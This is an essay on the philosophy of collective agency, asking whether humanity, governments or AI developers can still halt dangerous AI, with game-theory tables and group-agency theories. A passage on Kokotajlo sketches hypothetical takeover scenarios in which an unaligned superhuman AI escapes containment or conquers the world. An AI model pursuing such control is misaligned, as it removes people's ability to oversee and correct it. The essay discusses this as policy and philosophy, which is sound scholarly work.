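# Humanity as a Single Agent, and Its Point of No Return from AI

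## What it means to say that humanity can still stop dangerous AI

Humanity's point of no return from AI is the time after which people can no longer avert an AI catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is still years away. Many of the scientists, politicians and company heads who warn of such a catastrophe say this point has not come yet. They worry mainly that it may be impossible to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people in practically every field. Some want a slowdown, and others want a pause or a ban. The question of a point of no return is mostly about a *halt*, a worldwide stop to the development of AI beyond an agreed level of capability that lasts long enough to avert the danger.

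Whether humanity can still stop dangerous AI is a question about who would stop it, as well as about technology and time. When someone can still catch a train, that person can decide to run. But humanity has no common government or procedure for making decisions, so it is unclear what would have to be true of humanity for the claim to be true, or what would change on the day it became false.

### Who "we" are

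Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* states plainly that it is not too late to step back, but that the window to act is narrow and closing. The title of Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) gives the duty to governments but the ability to "we". That "we" could mean each of us, all of us together, an existing organised body, or one that people have yet to create.

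If "humanity can still stop dangerous AI" means that each of us can, it is false of nearly everybody. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, gives a simple example of something people can do together but not alone. You and two friends come across a broken-down car on a slight slope, and it would take all three of you to push it. Your friends dislike the driver and refuse to help. It would be good if the three of you pushed, and you should push if they did, but it cannot be that you ought to strain at the car by yourself. Sometimes "we should" does mean "each of us should". Lawford-Smith imagines a supermarket that will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains, so every customer's silence is necessary. A halt to AI development resembles the supermarket case because a single developer who carries on can ruin it, but it also resembles the car case because a developer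 who stops alone does not stop its rivals.

If "we" means all of humanity acting together, the claim that we can still stop dangerous AI is trivially true. People develop AI using chips, money and electricity, so development would stop if everyone involved stopped. This will remain true as long as people run the laboratories and data centres, however hopeless the politics become. *AI timelines and points of no return* calls the hopeless case a "soft" point of no return, in which people "can" in theory still switch the systems off, but too little geopolitical will remains to do it.

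Claims about organised bodies are easier to test. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Congress has members, votes and rules, so it makes sense to ask whether it could pass a given law within a year. But it cannot legislate for China. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that only a worldwide ban by governments would prevent the threat, and he would begin with bilateral agreements. Each of those governments can decide only for itself.

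Some of the bodies that might stop dangerous AI do not exist yet. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and, as Common Dreams reports, create a new Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. A treaty organisation would be the international counterpart. Anyone who relies on such a body assumes both that it could stop dangerous AI once it exists and that somebody who exists now can set it up in time.

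Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The second "we" can only mean the developers, since humanity at large does not improve AI models. He proposes three steps, each with a different actor, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes them. In the first, Anthropic alone will give outside evaluators the access that its employees have. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries will agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments stepping in where necessary. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, which Amodei admits would be considerably harder. A single company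 can take only the first step alone, and that step does not by itself slow AI development. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) identified the actors more specifically, writing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

"Humanity", like a loose "we", can leave unclear who should act. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that superintelligence was arriving and that "how humanity acts over the next year" would have great consequences (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian largely agreed, but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Wang did say that the whole industry would probably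 have to act differently, and he mentioned that Meta had delayed a model for months. Still, Fithian has a point, because a warning about what humanity does next doesn't commit any company to act.

### Kokotajlo's point of no return

The best-known definition of the point of no return in AI concerns a group much smaller than humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) defines it as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Kokotajlo was writing for people who plan their careers around AI risk. If dangerous AI may come soon, a plan that takes ten years to produce results is a poor one, because by then it may be too late. Kokotajlo argues that the deadline that matters is the day these people lose their influence, which comes before AI systems take political control of the world.

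He gives three examples in which that day arrives before any takeover. In one, a superhuman AI exists but its makers still keep it contained. Nobody knows how to align it (make its aims match what people want). Other developers will soon have their own version, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger, so they will deploy it. The outcome is then settled, even if the AI needs years to conquer the world.

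In another example, no AI is superhuman, but many weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy. Their capabilities grow much faster than the techniques for making them safe, and they are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. People worried about AI wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

In the remaining example, AI is good at very little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have ruined public reasoning in the places that matter. Factions with more money and data hold everybody's attention, and nobody has any hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people trying to reduce the risk breaks up, or becomes worse at finding the truth and good plans.

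Nobody in the three examples has lost the physical means of stopping. The superhuman AI is still in its box, and the other systems are weak. But one group has lost the power to change what other people do. In the first example, the rival developers could still refrain from building their version, but they won't, and the risk reducers have run out of time to persuade them. So the point of no return for Kokotajlo's "we" can pass while other people could still avert the catastrophe. This is even clearer in the variant at the end, where the risk reducers pass their point of no return if they quarrel and disband, but a government that has never heard of them is as able to act as it was before.

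Because the definition was meant for career planning, these features are a problem only if someone reads the date as humanity's point of no return. The wording is also inconsistent. Kokotajlo describes the point as losing the ability to reduce the risk significantly, but elsewhere as having significantly less influence over the future than before. A group that starts with a great deal of influence could lose half of it and still be able to do a lot. He also allows that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun.

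### Ord's perspective of humanity

Kokotajlo credits the idea behind his definition to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had said that people should pay more attention to the time when they can still do something about a catastrophe, and less to the time when it happens. Ord's "we" includes the hundred billion people who have lived, the nearly eight billion alive and all who may yet be born. People ordinarily ask the moral question "what should I do?" for themselves, sometimes for a country, and more recently for everyone alive. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord proposes also asking it for humanity across all these generations. He thinks that threats to the entire human future can only be seen properly at that scale.

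He acknowledges that the perspective can feel unnatural because "humanity is not a coherent agent": people disagree deeply, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He answers that this is true of all collective agents, yet people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities.

The answer works for interests but less well for action. Something can have interests without being able to act on them, as a newborn baby does, so one can ask what would be good for humanity without first showing that humanity can do anything. A company can act even when its people disagree, because its board can vote and the result counts as the company's decision. People disagree across humanity too, but there is no equivalent body whose vote would count as humanity's decision.

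Ord writes that people can pull back from the brink "if we choose", and he said in a 2019 talk that humanity's future is almost entirely within humanity's control. He bases this on where the danger comes from. He puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe, one that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, at no more than about one in 10,000 per century, and the risk from emerging technologies at roughly one in six over the next hundred years. He does not expect every reader to share these estimates, but even if they are right, they show only that the danger comes from human conduct, not that humanity can control it. A traffic jam comes entirely from the conduct of drivers, yet the drivers in it do not control it. Ord's humanity also consists mostly of people who are dead or not yet born, and only the living could carry out a halt.

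### Agents, abilities and obligations

An *agent* is something, such as a person, that has aims and beliefs and acts on them. A *group agent* is a group that forms its own aims and beliefs through some procedure and acts on them. A state or a company may be one. An *unorganised group* is a set of agents with no procedure for deciding together and no commitment to act as one. Lawford-Smith classes humanity as an unorganised group, though whether it is one depends on which tests for group agency one accepts.

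On the simplest account of *ability*, saying that an agent can do something means that it would succeed if it tried. That takes both skill and opportunity, so a pianist who is far from any piano has the skill to play but not the opportunity. This account is difficult to apply to humanity because it is hard to say what would count as humanity trying. Some people are now trying to stop dangerous AI and others are trying to build it, but neither group's effort is an effort by humanity as a whole.

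One way to avoid this problem is to speak of *collective ability*, which is what the members of a group can bring about together, whether or not the group is an agent. In an example discussed by Blomberg and Petersson (2020), Alessandro and Olivier can rescue two children, but only together, and each knows this and knows that the other knows it. It seems natural to tell the pair, "You must save the two children!" But they are only two people, and neither doubts the situation, whereas a halt would involve a great many people who disagree about whether there is any danger at all.

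Ability matters morally because of the principle that *ought implies can*, meaning that nobody is obliged to do what they are unable to do. Anyone who says that humanity must stop dangerous AI must therefore accept that it can. Lawford-Smith thinks that such demands on unorganised groups are mistaken because they require action from something that cannot act. Your two friends at the roadside *can* push the car but *won't*, and their refusal stops you as surely as a missing wheel would. It is much less clear whether the three of you, taken together, can't move the car or won't, and it is unclear in the same way whether humanity can't or won't stop dangerous AI.

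### Coordination and cooperation

Groups whose members could do something together often fail to do it, and they fail for different reasons. In a *coordination problem* everybody wants the same outcome but has to match their choices to reach it, as drivers must when they settle on a side of the road. In a *cooperation problem* each member does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all of them end up worse off if all defect. A change to a single number can turn one into the other. Suppose that two developers must each either stop or go on, and that the payoffs to each (invented here) are these:

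| What happens | Payoff in a coordination problem | Payoff in a cooperation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 | 4 |
| It goes on, the other stops | 3 | 5 |
| Both go on | 2 | 2 |
| It stops, the other goes on | 0 | 0 |

In the coordination column, a developer that expects the other to stop does better by stopping too (4 against 3), and it goes on only if it expects the other to go on. Trust or good information could be enough to get both to stop. In the cooperation column, going on has the higher payoff whether the other stops (5 against 4) or goes on (2 against 0), so a developer has reason to cheat even if it is certain that its rival will stop. Somebody has to change the payoffs in this case, for instance with inspections and penalties.

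Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* offers some evidence about which column describes AI. It reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. If he meant it, he belongs in the coordination column. Hunt also writes that each company feels compelled to speed ahead because its competitors are doing so, but that fits both columns, since in both a developer that expects its rival to go on will go on as well. To tell which column applies, one would have to know what a developer would do if it were sure that the others had stopped. Hunt's evidence about states is mixed. He sees a clear incentive for the major military powers to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence, which points to the cooperation column, but he also says that no nation has an interest in losing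 control of its military systems. Much may depend on whether a government thinks it is more likely to gain that advantage or to lose control.

### The four-bloc example

The following example is invented. Its dates and numbers are not a forecast, and it leaves out nearly everything that makes real politics complicated.

The world has four blocs, A, B, C and D. Each has a government that can decide for it, and no authority stands above the four. The number of powers that can build dangerous AI grows each year, and so does the number that must stop if there is to be a halt:

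| Year | Who can build dangerous AI, and so must stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | A, B and C |
| 3 | A, B, C and D |
| 4 and after | All four blocs, and also builders outside any bloc's control |

A verified treaty, which lets each party check that the others are complying, takes one year to set up. That year is the *lead time*, the time between starting to organise a halt and having one in force. The scenario does not specify what the blocs want, how seriously they take the danger, or whether they face a coordination or a cooperation problem.

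## What makes a group an agent, and whether humanity is one

The four-bloc example assumes that each bloc can decide for itself but that the four together cannot. People disagree within blocs as well as between them, so the difference must lie in how the people in a bloc work together.

Some philosophers and social theorists deny that any group is an agent. The sociologist Max Weber argued that groups cannot think or form intentions, and that there is no way to tell a collective action from many people each doing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces much of the later scepticism to him and to the philosopher H. D. Lewis. The philosopher Peter French replies that some statements can be true only of groups, since no individual can disband or pass an amendment. But this doesn't show that groups are agents, because a crowd can disperse,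 which no individual can do, and few people would call a crowd an agent.

If the sceptics are right, strictly speaking only presidents, legislators and officials can stop AI development, and neither the United States nor humanity can. A country would still differ from humanity, because some of its people hold offices whose decisions the others carry out. A sceptic can therefore treat the usual tests for group agency as tests of how organised a group is.

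### Crowds and organisations

French divides groups into aggregates and conglomerates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, an aggregate may be a loose collection of people, such as the crowd at a car accident, or a set of people with something in common, such as Korean War veterans. A conglomerate has an internal structure, including procedures for making decisions and accepting new members, and it remains the same body when people join or leave.

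States and AI companies are clearly conglomerates. A company still owes its debts after it replaces its chief executive. The United Nations Security Council is a conglomerate too. Ten of its fifteen seats rotate among elected members, and the UN Charter fixes how it votes. Humanity also outlasts its members, but it has no decision procedure and people belong to it because of a trait they share, so on French's test it is an aggregate, like the veterans.

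The philosopher Larry May describes an intermediate type of group, the "putative group", which is an aggregate with enough potential leadership and solidarity to set up a decision procedure but which has not yet done so. The four blocs could well be such a group, since four governments can send negotiators to a meeting. It is less clear who would convene eight billion people.

A group can pass French's test on paper alone. A committee that has not met for ten years may still have rules and a list of members. To tell whether a group is an agent, one also has to look at what it can do with its structure.

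### Beliefs, aims and the capacity to act on them

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's account of agency. On their account, an agent needs states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and a capacity to process both and act on them. Any person, machine or group that meets all three conditions is an agent.

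The conditions for being an agent are not very demanding. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to set cups and bottles upright on a table. The robot is a simple agent because it detects when a bottle is on its side and adjusts its movements to the bottle's size and distance. A sunflower that turns towards the sun is not an agent, because it copes with hardly any variation in its circumstances.

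Groups can fail to be agents for the same reason. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in trouble in the water and form a human chain to save it. The rescue succeeds, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan those individuals would have come up with. A company or a church, by contrast, has established ways of working out what to do when circumstances change, so there is usually some fact about how it would respond.

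By this standard states and AI companies are agents, and Pettit's own examples include states and commercial companies. If a rival releases a better model, an AI company's managers can revise its forecasts and move its staff to other work. The Security Council is a less certain case. It can determine that a situation threatens peace, its charter gives it the aim of keeping the peace, and it can order sanctions. Like a company, it relies on others to carry out its orders, but it can't discipline a great power the way a company can dismiss an employee who ignores an instruction. Humanity is like the people on the beach, because to predict what it would do about a new warning from AI researchers, one would have to work out what each government and company would do.

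### Three powers vote on a halt

Giving humanity a vote would not by itself make it an agent. Suppose that in year 2 of the four-bloc example, the three powers that must stop, A, B and C, set up a council that decides every question by majority vote. They vote on whether AI is dangerous, whether a halt would work, and whether they should halt. All three accept that they should halt if and only if AI is dangerous and a halt would work.

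| | AI is dangerous | A halt would work | We should halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each power's views are consistent, but the council accepts that AI is dangerous and that a halt would work while rejecting the conclusion that follows. This is the *discursive dilemma*, in which a group may have to choose between following its members' views on every question and having a consistent view of its own.

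The inconsistency makes it hard to reason with the council as a body. The council already accepts both claims that support a halt, so its official position doesn't show what would change its decision. An advocate of a halt would have to look at the members' individual views instead. Convincing B that a halt could work, or C that the danger is real, would add the vote needed for a majority.

Hobbes thought that a group could act as one by taking the majority's view as its own, and Pettit finds the same idea in Locke and Rousseau. The dilemma shows that this can fail. According to Pettit, other impossibility results show that the same problem affects roughly any procedure that settles the group's view on each question from the members' views on that question alone.

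His simplest remedy is a straw vote. The members vote on one question at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. If results clash, they discuss which to give up. In the example, the third vote clashes with the first two. The council can decide to halt although two of its three members are against it, deny the danger although two believe in it, or deny that a halt would work although two think it would. Each of these positions is consistent, but most of the members reject part of it. Pettit concludes that a group agent has to form its own views, because it cannot simply derive them from those of its members. This requires more than a majority vote on each question.

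The council's voting procedure determines its decision, even though every member's opinions stay the same. If the council votes only on the danger and on whether a halt would work, and then draws the conclusion from those votes, it halts development. If it votes only on whether to halt, development continues.

Members can also exploit the procedure. If B knows that the council will derive its decision from the first two votes, B can block the halt by voting that AI is not dangerous, although it believes the opposite. If the council instead always lets earlier votes stand, whoever sets the agenda can ask first whether to halt and get a no, then ask whether AI is dangerous and get a yes. To stay consistent, the council must then deny that a halt would work, whatever the members think.

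Even with an honest vote and a consistent result, B and C would have to close their own laboratories after voting not to. Pettit makes the *acquiescence* of the members a condition of group agency, meaning that they have to play their own parts and accept that others play theirs. They must do so intentionally, but not necessarily gladly. Someone who takes a job only because the alternative is starvation may still be acting as a member of the company. A sovereign power, however, usually has alternatives that a starving worker lacks. If no member is willing to revise its vote, Pettit says, the group has failed and may have to dissolve.

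The Security Council handles disagreement differently. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. If A, B and C each had a veto, C would block the statement that AI is dangerous, B would block the statement that a halt would work, and either would block the halt. The council would not contradict itself, since it could never adopt a claim that one of these members rejected. But A would block the opposite claims, so the council would have no view on AI, and development would continue by default.

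### Rational unity

The philosopher Carol Rovane offers a test that comes closer to capturing what the three powers lack. As Stephanie Collins presents it in *Abilities and Obligations*, a group becomes an agent once there is a commitment to making it rationally unified as a whole, so that its beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears form one consistent, interlocking bundle. The group doesn't have to have reached that state, and few individuals have.

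A state can pass this test even if two of its ministries work against each other, as long as its officials believe they have to resolve the conflict. An AI company can pass too, because if its safety promises conflict with its release schedule, somebody there has to change one of them or at least explain the conflict. The Security Council does much worse on this test than on French's. Its members may try hard to keep their own foreign policies consistent, but they have little reason to keep the Council's positions consistent. If a veto leads the Council to condemn one invasion and stay silent about another, no member has to reconcile the two.

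According to Collins, humanity lacks the commitment altogether. She leaves open whether members must commit themselves jointly or whether separate commitments are enough. Humanity would meet neither requirement, since most people have never thought about whether humanity's beliefs and aims fit together. Collins lists humanity among the groups that all theorists agree are not agents, although she thinks such groups can still have abilities.

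She overstates the agreement. Toby Ord conceded elsewhere that humanity is not a coherent agent, but in *The Precipice* (2020) he looks at it "as a group agent" to ask whether it is patient or prudent. He leaves open whether this is more than a useful way of diagnosing humanity's weaknesses.

### The case for humanity

In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025), Anders Sandberg takes Ord's language more literally. He argues that humanity has a character, that it shows collective agency and something like free will, and that it might one day be a truly autonomous agent. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive, long-lasting and highly coordinated social structure that changes its environment in an organised way for reasons that persist. He admits it is debatable whether the world is coordinated enough to qualify yet.

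Sandberg argues that global civilisation probably has a character, and could have had a different one, because past societies differed in theirs. The Vikings colonised by wintering somewhere and staying if it suited them, the classical Greeks planned their colonies in advance, and the Chinese empire expanded mainly by integrating and governing its neighbours. He attributes such differences to how societies treat risk and future gains, form beliefs and combine individuals' actions.

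That may be so, but a character in this sense is only a stable pattern of behaviour. A stock market can be volatile for decades without being an agent. Sandberg himself doubts that markets can be virtuous, because they produce prosperity through traders' self-interest, without anyone needing to aim at it. An AI race in which every company speeds up because its competitors do looks much more like a market than a decision.

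Sandberg's argument about free will answers the objection that history follows general laws whatever people intend. On this view, humanity might be predictable in the way that a gas has a predictable pressure however its molecules collide. Following Karl Popper, Sandberg replies that new ideas are unpredictable and can spread from a few people to the whole world. In 1944 one meeting at Bretton Woods, with particular people in the room and a fair amount of chance, set up the postwar monetary system. Others object that history is too chaotic for humanity to have any reasons of its own, and he replies that institutions give collective behaviour a lasting structure. The Bretton Woods example shows that the future is not fixed, but the delegates and their governments made the choice there, and they could have made it without humanity being an agent.

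Sandberg has better evidence in the response to environmental risks. Scientists noticed certain risks, activists and intellectuals took up the issue, and national and international organisations responded with laws, treaties and projects. That sequence looks like an agent forming a belief and acting on it. One of his examples of coordination is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It is more than a very large version of the human chain on the beach, because its parties meet regularly and can tighten the limits as the science changes, which gives the world a procedure for responding to new circumstances on this one subject.

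Sandberg thinks that to be autonomous, humanity would have to control its actions through rational reflection, and that its institutions cannot do this while the world remains a "semi-anarchic" system of states. He concludes that humanity has little autonomy at present but may slowly be gaining it.

### Agency by degrees

Sandberg's conclusion makes sense only if agency comes in degrees, and most of the tests allow for that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the line between aggregates and conglomerates depends on a group's size, how complex its organisation is and how far its members share a commitment to its goals and values. List and Pettit's conditions allow for more and less capable agents, from the tabletop robot to a state. Rovane's test seems closer to yes-or-no, since the group agent comes into existence with the commitment. But Collins admits that it can be hard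 to tell when a commitment has arisen in a large movement such as vegetarianism.

A group can also be more of an agent about some things than others. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can decide together about refrigerants, but this gives them no way to decide about AI. Even if humanity is an agent to some degree, a halt depends on its ability to make and carry out a decision about AI in particular, which it can hardly do at present.

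Sandberg finds that humanity's autonomy has increased tremendously over the past few centuries. But in the four-bloc example, two powers must stop in year 1 and four in year 3, so an agent that takes centuries to form would arrive much too late. Sandberg suggests that AI might speed things up by helping people to coordinate. He also suggests that humanity might never become autonomous on its own, though he stresses that nobody has proved this. If he is right, people could need advanced AI before they could decide together whether to build it.

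### Speaking for humanity and ruling it

People could try to make humanity an agent by giving it a spokesperson. Pettit takes from Hobbes the idea of a group that authorises a spokesperson, whose word then settles what the group believes and wants rather than reporting what it already thinks. When the spokesperson says "we will stop", the group then intends to stop, but only because its members have agreed to act on what the spokesperson says. The UN Secretary-General can speak in the name of humanity today, but this commits nobody to doing anything, so a body that only speaks for humanity would not make it an agent.

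A world government with inspectors and police could make people stop, but that would not necessarily make humanity an agent either. Members of a group agent may be coerced into taking part, but Pettit counts people as members only if they can at least foresee that what they do contributes to what the group does. If a distant authority cuts the power to a data centre and the engineers there don't know why, the authority has governed them without their taking part in its decision. Pettit also points out that a group under a dictator might not be a group agent at all, but just one very powerful individual whom other people obey.

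An assembly of states would avoid that problem, but its decision to halt would be the act of a group agent whose members are about two hundred states, most of them made up of millions of people. Whether that counts as humanity acting depends on how far those people knowingly go along with their governments. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in a democracy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton" differs from both a spokesperson and a group agent. Sandberg explains it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can enforce its decisions. The term describes where power lies, but not whom the agency speaks for, who takes part in its decisions, or how well it reasons. Either a democratic world federation or a tyranny could be a singleton. Sandberg accepts that a singleton might be good at reducing risk, but warns that it might also be profoundly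 unvirtuous. If a tyrannical singleton halted AI, the tyrant would have stopped it and most people would only have obeyed.

Sandberg doesn't think humanity needs a singleton to become autonomous, since a person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses. A halt may not require humanity to be an agent. Pettit argues that group agents can pledge their intentions to others when being trusted is worth enough to them. Pledging an intention means giving up in advance the excuse that they changed their minds. In year 1 of the four-bloc example, A and B could pledge to each other to stop, and then keep their word. A and B would each have to be an agent to do this, but the pair as a whole and the rest of the world would not.

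## What an unorganised group is able to do

In August 2014 a train at a station in Perth, Western Australia, trapped a man against the platform. Dozens of commuters pushed together until the train tilted far enough to free him. Anne Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* uses the case to show that people with little or no organisation can willingly bring things about. None of the commuters could have moved the train alone, and, like strangers who form a human chain on a beach, they were not a group agent. If they were still able to free the man, humanity may be able to stop dangerous AI without being an agent. That depends on what it means for such a group to be "able" to do something.

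### Why a group that is not an agent might have abilities

Collins gives three reasons to drop the assumption that every ability belongs to a single agent. The assumption is natural because philosophers usually reserve the word "ability" for powers that an agent exercises through intentional behaviour. A vase's power to break is not an ability in this sense, because a vase is not an agent. Speaking English is an ability because a speaker can usually stay silent, but understanding English is not, because a person who understands it cannot choose not to when somebody speaks.

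Collins's first reason is that the members' contributions are related to each other. When a mob storms the Capitol, each rioter can play a part, but only the mob can make the parts happen together, because no rioter can make the others act at the right moment. Her second reason is that a group can often produce the same outcome in many ways. Humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable, and it still could if one person ran out of money for flights while another became able to cut down trees. So humanity's ability is not the same as any particular set of individual abilities. Her third reason is that the group's ability sometimes gives a better explanation. People who buy and sell milk end up standardising its price, and she finds it more coherent to say that they were able to do this together than to list what each of them wanted and could do.

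Collins grants that these reasons support the view that groups have abilities but don't prove it. The third reason seems the weakest, because economists already explain milk prices by supply and demand, and it is unclear what "and the traders were able to do it" adds to that explanation.

Collins applies the word "ability" only to agents and to things that consist of agents. This answers a sceptic who says that "able" here means only "possible", as when Krakatoa is "able" to erupt or a pill is "able" to cure a headache. Her reason is that we care whether people's choices produced something, even if those people never formed a group. A passage through a forest, for example, may exist because the plants happened to grow that way, or because thousands of people wore them down by walking there over the years, though no single walker cleared it. Her restriction also leaves out some things that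 people do together. Collins and her mother are able to make eye contact, since either can close her eyes, but hearing each other when they are close by doesn't count, because neither can choose not to.

This reply shows that humanity differs from a volcano, but it may not show that humanity has abilities. In *Joint Abilities* (2025), Maike Albertzart argues that whoever has an ability can choose whether to exercise it. Each walker can choose where to walk, but nobody chooses whether the walkers together wear a path. She would say that they have a joint "potentiality" to wear one. The difference between an ability and a potentiality matters for AI because people who say that humanity can stop it usually mean that somebody could decide to stop it.

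### Four definitions

Felix Pinkert's definition is the strictest. The members of a group are immediately able to do something together if exactly one possible pattern of actions stands out as a way of doing it, and each relevant member believes that she has to do her part for the group to succeed. Pinkert also allows for abilities that a group reaches in stages, by first doing something that puts it in a position to do the rest, provided the members believe that the first step will have this effect.

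Schwenkenbecher defines two agents as jointly able to produce an outcome if each can do a part, the parts are compatible and would together produce the outcome, and the agents are "in principle capable of intentionally combining them". Collins extends this definition to groups of any size.

Sean Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, applies the simple "would succeed if it tried" account of ability to groups, and counts likely success as enough. He therefore has to explain how an unorganised group can try. He imagines people on a beach who each intend to save a drowning swimmer if the others will help. They frantically discuss how to do it but run out of time. It seems right to say that they tried to save the swimmer. This can't mean that each of them tried to, since each knew it was impossible alone and was only trying to help. Aas concludes that the group tried, and that its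 trying may consist simply of each member being prepared to act if the others do. Willing people can still be unable to act together, for instance if they have no common language.

According to Collins's definition, a group is able to produce an outcome if and only if each member can act in ways that form part of a pattern that would *robustly* secure it. An outcome is robust if it would still have come about had things gone slightly differently, and so does not depend on luck.

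Collins argues against Pinkert that there are many ways to storm a building, and that people buying milk have no beliefs about their part in setting its price. The Perth commuters are also a problem for Pinkert. If more of them pushed than the train required, nobody's push was necessary, and anyone who realised this lacked the belief that Pinkert demands. But it would be odd if having too many helpers made the commuters unable to free the man. Schwenkenbecher (2023), in *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium*, uses the term "wide joint necessity" for cases like this, where a task takes several people but more are available than it needs.

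Collins objects to Schwenkenbecher that a group may produce some outcomes only if its members do not intend them, as with falling asleep. This matters little for a halt, which people could hardly keep up for years without intending to. Her objection to Aas is more relevant. She argues that trying can get in the way of success, as when a pianist plays well except when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous. Talks about a halt might similarly lead developers to rush to finish before it begins. By Aas's definition, the developers would then be unable to stop as a group, even though each could stop at any time.

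### Noses, darts and the Berlin Wall

Collins tests her definition on several examples. The table adds what the other three definitions seem to imply about them.

| Outcome | Pinkert | Schwenkenbecher | Aas | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who can touch their nose does so at 4 p.m. next Tuesday | Not able until people know of the plan | Able | Able if word reaches everyone | Able |
| Fifty random philosophers each hit the bull's-eye tonight | Depends on what "possible" means | Not able | Not able | Not able |
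| The Berlin Wall falls (as of early 1989) | Not able | Able | Probably able | Probably able |
| The Berlin Wall falls on 9 November 1989 (as of early 1989) | Not able | Able | Doubtful | Not able |
| Two journalists, each with half of a scandal, bring down the government | Not able until each knows that she is needed | Able | Able | Able |

Collins thinks humanity is able to have everyone touch their nose at a set time, and that this sounds ludicrous only because so few people would bother. If aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless everybody did it, nobody would question the ability. In her view, the threat would give people a reason to use an ability they already have. On Pinkert's definition, the threat would create the ability, because hardly anyone would have any belief about a worldwide touching of noses until it arrived.

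The philosophers at the dartboard show why Collins requires robustness. If all fifty hit the bull's-eye tonight, it would be a fluke. Even if each is a superb player who hits it half the time, the chance that all fifty succeed is (1/2)<sup>50</sup>, or about one in a quadrillion. On Pinkert's definition they might still count as able to do it, if a "possible" pattern is anything that could happen and each philosopher believes that she has to hit.

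Albertzart reverses the example by imagining a large crowd of bad players who need only one bull's-eye among them. If each player has a one in a hundred chance, at least one of fifty players will hit it about 39 per cent of the time, and at least one of a thousand about 99.996 per cent of the time. Albertzart says that Collins and Schwenkenbecher must count such robust success as an ability. She compares the crowd to a lottery player who lives for ever and is almost certain to win eventually, but who still isn't able to pick the right numbers. Collins could accept the result, since someone who needed a single bull's-eye could sensibly hire a thousand bad players. But the example shows that a group can very reliably produce something that nobody in it controls.

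The Berlin Wall is a harder case for Collins than she allows. She says that in early 1989 there was probably an ability to bring it down, though not to bring it down on 9 November, because that outcome is too specific. But touching noses at four o'clock next Tuesday is just as specific. If everyone could agree on a time for that, East Germans and their border guards could have agreed on a date for opening the Wall. Perhaps Collins means that the events that led to the Wall's fall could easily have led to it on another day. That is true, but then she is judging the Wall by what people were likely to do and the nose-touching by what they could do if everybody cooperated. Her definition mentions only what the members are able to do, so it fits the second standard better.

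### Four verdicts on a halt

Collins's definition implies that humanity is able to halt AI, because everyone involved can stop and development would end if they all did. This is still true in year 4 of the four-bloc example, because the builders outside the blocs' control are also people who can stop.

Schwenkenbecher's definition leads to the same answer if "in principle" is read generously enough. She recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic, enormous numbers of strangers stayed at home, and places with high compliance reported a rapid fall in infections. But governments had ordered people to stay at home, so this is weak evidence of what humanity can do without organisation. Her view of such large groups has changed. Bill Wringe reports in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* that she once denied that humanity had duties, on the grounds that its members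 could not coordinate appropriately. Her book, however, gives a qualified defence of obligations on that scale.

On Aas's definition, the group's ability to stop changes over time. Suppose that in year 1, A and B are each willing to stop if the other does. They can negotiate and inspect each other's laboratories, so their willingness will probably lead them to stop. By year 4, even if every builder in the world were willing, many would have no way of finding out about the others, like the people on the beach without a common language.

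How much this matters depends on whether the builders could remove the obstacle. Aas and Lawford-Smith disagree about a similar case, the German army under Hitler. Lawford-Smith thinks the army could not have assassinated him, because too few officers dared to signal their willingness. Aas replies that it depends on what they could have done about the mistrust. If ideas of honour kept them from deceiving the secret police, they could have given up those ideas, signalled to each other and then acted. Wringe goes further and argues that if the soldiers would have stopped Hitler had each tried in the right way, then there is a sense in which together they could have stopped him, whether or not they could coordinate. On Aas's approach, whether a halt is possible would depend partly on verification, while on Wringe's, verification would affect how people come to use an ability they already have.

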